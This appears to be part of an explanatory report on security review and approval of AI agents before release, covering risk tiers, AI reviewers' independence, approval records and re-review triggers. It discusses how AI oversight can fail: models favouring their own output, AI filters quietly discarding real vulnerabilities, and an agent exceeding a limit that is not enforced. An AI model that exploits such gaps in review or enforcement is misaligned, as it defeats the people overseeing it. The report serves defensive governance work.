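AWS recommends a light review for routine changes and a deep review with a second reviewer for novel or security-sensitive ones. It warns that reviewers who are sent everything start approving by reflex, as users do when repeatedly asked to confirm single actions. For scanner results, it suggests blocking a release on critical findings, asking for a justification for high-severity ones and only tracking medium-severity ones.

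Applied to whole agents, a scheme might look like this:

| What the agent can do without another decision | Example | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Read public material and write drafts | An agent that summarises published manuals | Automatic checks, with some cases also going to a person |
| Read private data or text from strangers, with effects that are easy to reverse | An agent that drafts replies for staff to send | A short independent review of its permissions and paths |
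| Cause costly or irreversible effects | An agent that refunds customers or merges code | A full independent review, new attack tests and a senior official's acceptance of the remaining risk |

If automatic checks can clear half of the 20 weekly requests in the earlier example, 10 remain for a team that can handle 15, so the backlog shrinks by five a week instead of growing.

The weak point is how agents are sorted into tiers. If builders choose the tier for their own agent, they have an obvious reason to choose a low one, and they are in effect approving their own work again. The tier should depend on facts that software can check, such as which credentials the agent holds and which of its tools can send or change something. An agent that holds a payment credential belongs in the top tier even if its builders describe it as an assistant.

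In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Betz and Shah (2026) describe how Google Cloud has automated much of this work. AI agents compare each product's design with more than 200 security requirements and flag signs of high risk for human engineers to examine. A continually updated file on each product replaces the static threat model. After launch, another system checks production for changes that break the requirements and starts automatic repairs.

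The pipeline shows that a large company can run something like tiered review at scale. Betz and Shah do not report how many high-risk launches the agents miss, so it is not yet clear how safe the results are. They also do not say whether the engineers who receive the flagged launches can stop them, or whether those engineers work outside the product team.

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 yearly launches are high-risk and the agents miss 5% of those. Five high-risk products would then launch each year without a person looking at them. Checking a random tenth of the launches rated low-risk would find, on average, one such product every two years. The company could measure the miss rate sooner by submitting some invented launches with known dangers each month and counting how many the agents flag.

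### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

Using one AI system to review another's work costs little and avoids a backlog. AWS states as a critical principle that the agent that wrote some code should not also review it. A fresh session helps because it starts without the reasoning that led to the design. But two sessions of the same model can miss the same flaws, so AWS advises using a different model where practical. This is meant to lower the correlation r in the earlier arithmetic, but AWS gives no measurement of how far it falls, and models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

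In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a good reason not to let a model decide whether its own design is ready for release. However, Epoch AI was not testing security reviews, and the finding doesn't show how a model would judge a different model's code.

Anthropic has tried something similar for risk assessment. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, includes Claude's own review of the report's assessment of the risks from Claude models. Such a review might well find errors of reasoning, but it can't count as independent, because the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the models being assessed and comes from the same company.

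AI reviewers also miss different things from people. Anderson cites a February 2026 study in which misleading comments in code made no statistically significant difference to how well AI reviewers found vulnerabilities. But the study also found persistent blind spots, including complex rules about who may do what, which matter a great deal in an agent that acts on other people's authority. However, AWS, which sells an AI scanner, recommends AI scanning in *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* because it can find broken permissions in chains of agents. Models have also improved since February, so a team would do better to plant a few permission flaws and see which ones its own reviewer finds.

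Letting AI filter other tools' findings carries a less visible risk. In another study that Anderson cites, the best setup removed 92.7% of false alarms but also about 22% of the real vulnerabilities. For example, if 100 of 280 findings were real, the filter would leave a person about 91 to read, but it would also remove about 22 real flaws, and nobody would know to look for them.

Relying on an AI reviewer is safer when someone can check its findings. Google's code scanning system tries each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before alerting developers, so a working exploit confirms the finding regardless of the model's assessment. No comparable check exists for a report that the code is safe. Letting an AI reviewer stop a release, or send it to a person, therefore requires much less evidence of its reliability than letting it approve one.

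Independence also depends on who controls the reviewer. If the building team writes the reviewer's instructions, chooses which files it receives and can rerun it until the agent passes, the team is in effect approving its own work, even if the reviewer is an unrelated model. The security team should control the instructions, file selection and reruns, and keep the results of every run, including the failed ones.

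### What an approval should record

An approval is useful later only if someone can tell exactly what it covered. OpenAI recommends an inventory that lists each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the data and systems it can reach, and the actions it can take. Its advice on threat models adds the paths along which data and authority flow, the credible ways to abuse them, and the changes that should trigger another review. For the support agent that issues refunds, a complete record might contain:

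- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and memory settings, with the permissions behind each credential
- the authorised task, for example refunding duplicate payments up to a fixed amount
- each harmful path the reviewers traced, the control that stops it and the result of testing that control directly
- the attack success rate for each harmful outcome, with the number of attempts and the names of the people who made them
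- each unfixed weakness, the person who has to fix it and the deadline
- any objection from a reviewer and the answer to it
- who responds to an incident, how they stop the agent and what has to happen before it resumes
- the remaining harm, the reason for accepting it, the person who accepted it and the date on which the approval expires

A separate NIST control, CA-5, requires the organisation to keep a plan of action with milestones for fixing known weaknesses, and to update it as new findings arrive. Without such a plan, nobody is responsible for the fixes promised for after launch, and they tend to be forgotten once the launch has succeeded.

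The reason for accepting the risk should be written out in a full sentence. If the company accepted it because the agent handles only ten refunds a day, that reason no longer applies when the agent handles a thousand. METR's October review illustrates the same problem on a larger scale, because confidence based on a model's limited capabilities can't be carried over to its successor.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

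Some risk remains with every useful agent, so somebody has to accept it. Under CA-6, a senior official explicitly accepts the risk and is accountable for it. For federal systems, the official must be a federal employee, so an agency cannot hand the decision to a contractor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, but do not specify who the owner should be.

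The builders are a poor choice to give final approval because their delivery date is at stake. The reviewers are also a poor choice, because if they accept a risk, they will want that decision to prove right, and they will be checking it themselves the next time they assess the agent. NIST's rule that assessors may not act as management largely rules out approval by reviewers.

The best person to give final approval is usually an executive who would have to answer for the harm, such as the head of customer service for an agent that handles refunds. That person may also want the launch, so the reviewers' power to block it needs some protection. A company could let a block stand until someone more senior than the launch's sponsor overrules it in writing, with a reason and an expiry date. The company could then still overrule reviewers who are too cautious, but it would have a record of who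 made the decision.

Reviewers can usually approve an agent with conditions. For example, they might allow it to issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, require a person to approve larger ones, and review the agent again after a month of real use. Such conditions let a useful agent start work while the company learns how it behaves. The payment system has to enforce the refund limit, because the agent could exceed a limit that exists only in the approval record.

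### Which changes reopen an approval

Besides new tools, data access and autonomy, OpenAI counts a new execution environment as a reason to review an agent again. A new model, new instructions and new memory settings belong on the list as well, because each can invalidate evidence behind the original approval:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Attack success rates, and any harmful task the old model was unable to complete | Attack tests, including new attacks written for this agent |
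| Instructions | The agreement between the agent's stated objective and its authorised task | The comparison with the task statement, and tests of any rule that changed |
| Tools | The list of harmful paths and combinations | Path tracing, and direct tests of the new permissions |
| Data | The trust given to each source, and the estimate of what could leak | The check of who can write to the new source and who may see it |
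| Memory | Tests that started each session afresh | Tests across several sessions and between users |
| Autonomy | The worst effect possible before another decision | A full independent review and a new acceptance of the remaining risk |

Changes that a supplier makes to a component count too, even if the building team did nothing.

Reopening an approval does not always require a full review. A corrected spelling mistake in the instructions might need only an automatic test run, while permission to merge code needs a full review. SPARTA has people assess a proposed change before making it if it could affect the system's boundary, its controls or the accepted risk. Significant changes then go to the official who authorised the system, who decides whether to ask for more assessment, change the conditions or authorise the system again. This keeps the builders from deciding for themselves that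 their change is insignificant.

Builders can also miss a change or fail to report it. Software can compare the running agent with the approved record every day and alert the security team to any difference in model version, instructions, tool definitions or permissions. NIST notes that robust continuous monitoring reduces the need for separate reauthorisation. Monitoring can't detect every change, though. A hosted model might behave differently under the same version name, so the security team should also rerun a fixed set of attack tests at regular intervals.

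Small changes can also add up to a combination of abilities that nobody has approved as a whole. An agent might gain a read-only tool in March, a wider search in May and a slightly higher refund limit in July, each well below the threshold for a full review. If the approval has an expiry date, someone has to review the complete agent when that date arrives.

Providers also retire old models, which can force the team to switch on a date it did not choose. If the team waits until the last week to test the replacement, it will again have to weigh a security finding against a deadline. Starting the review as soon as the provider announces the retirement gives the team time to fix any problems, or to withdraw some of the agent's permissions until the new model passes.
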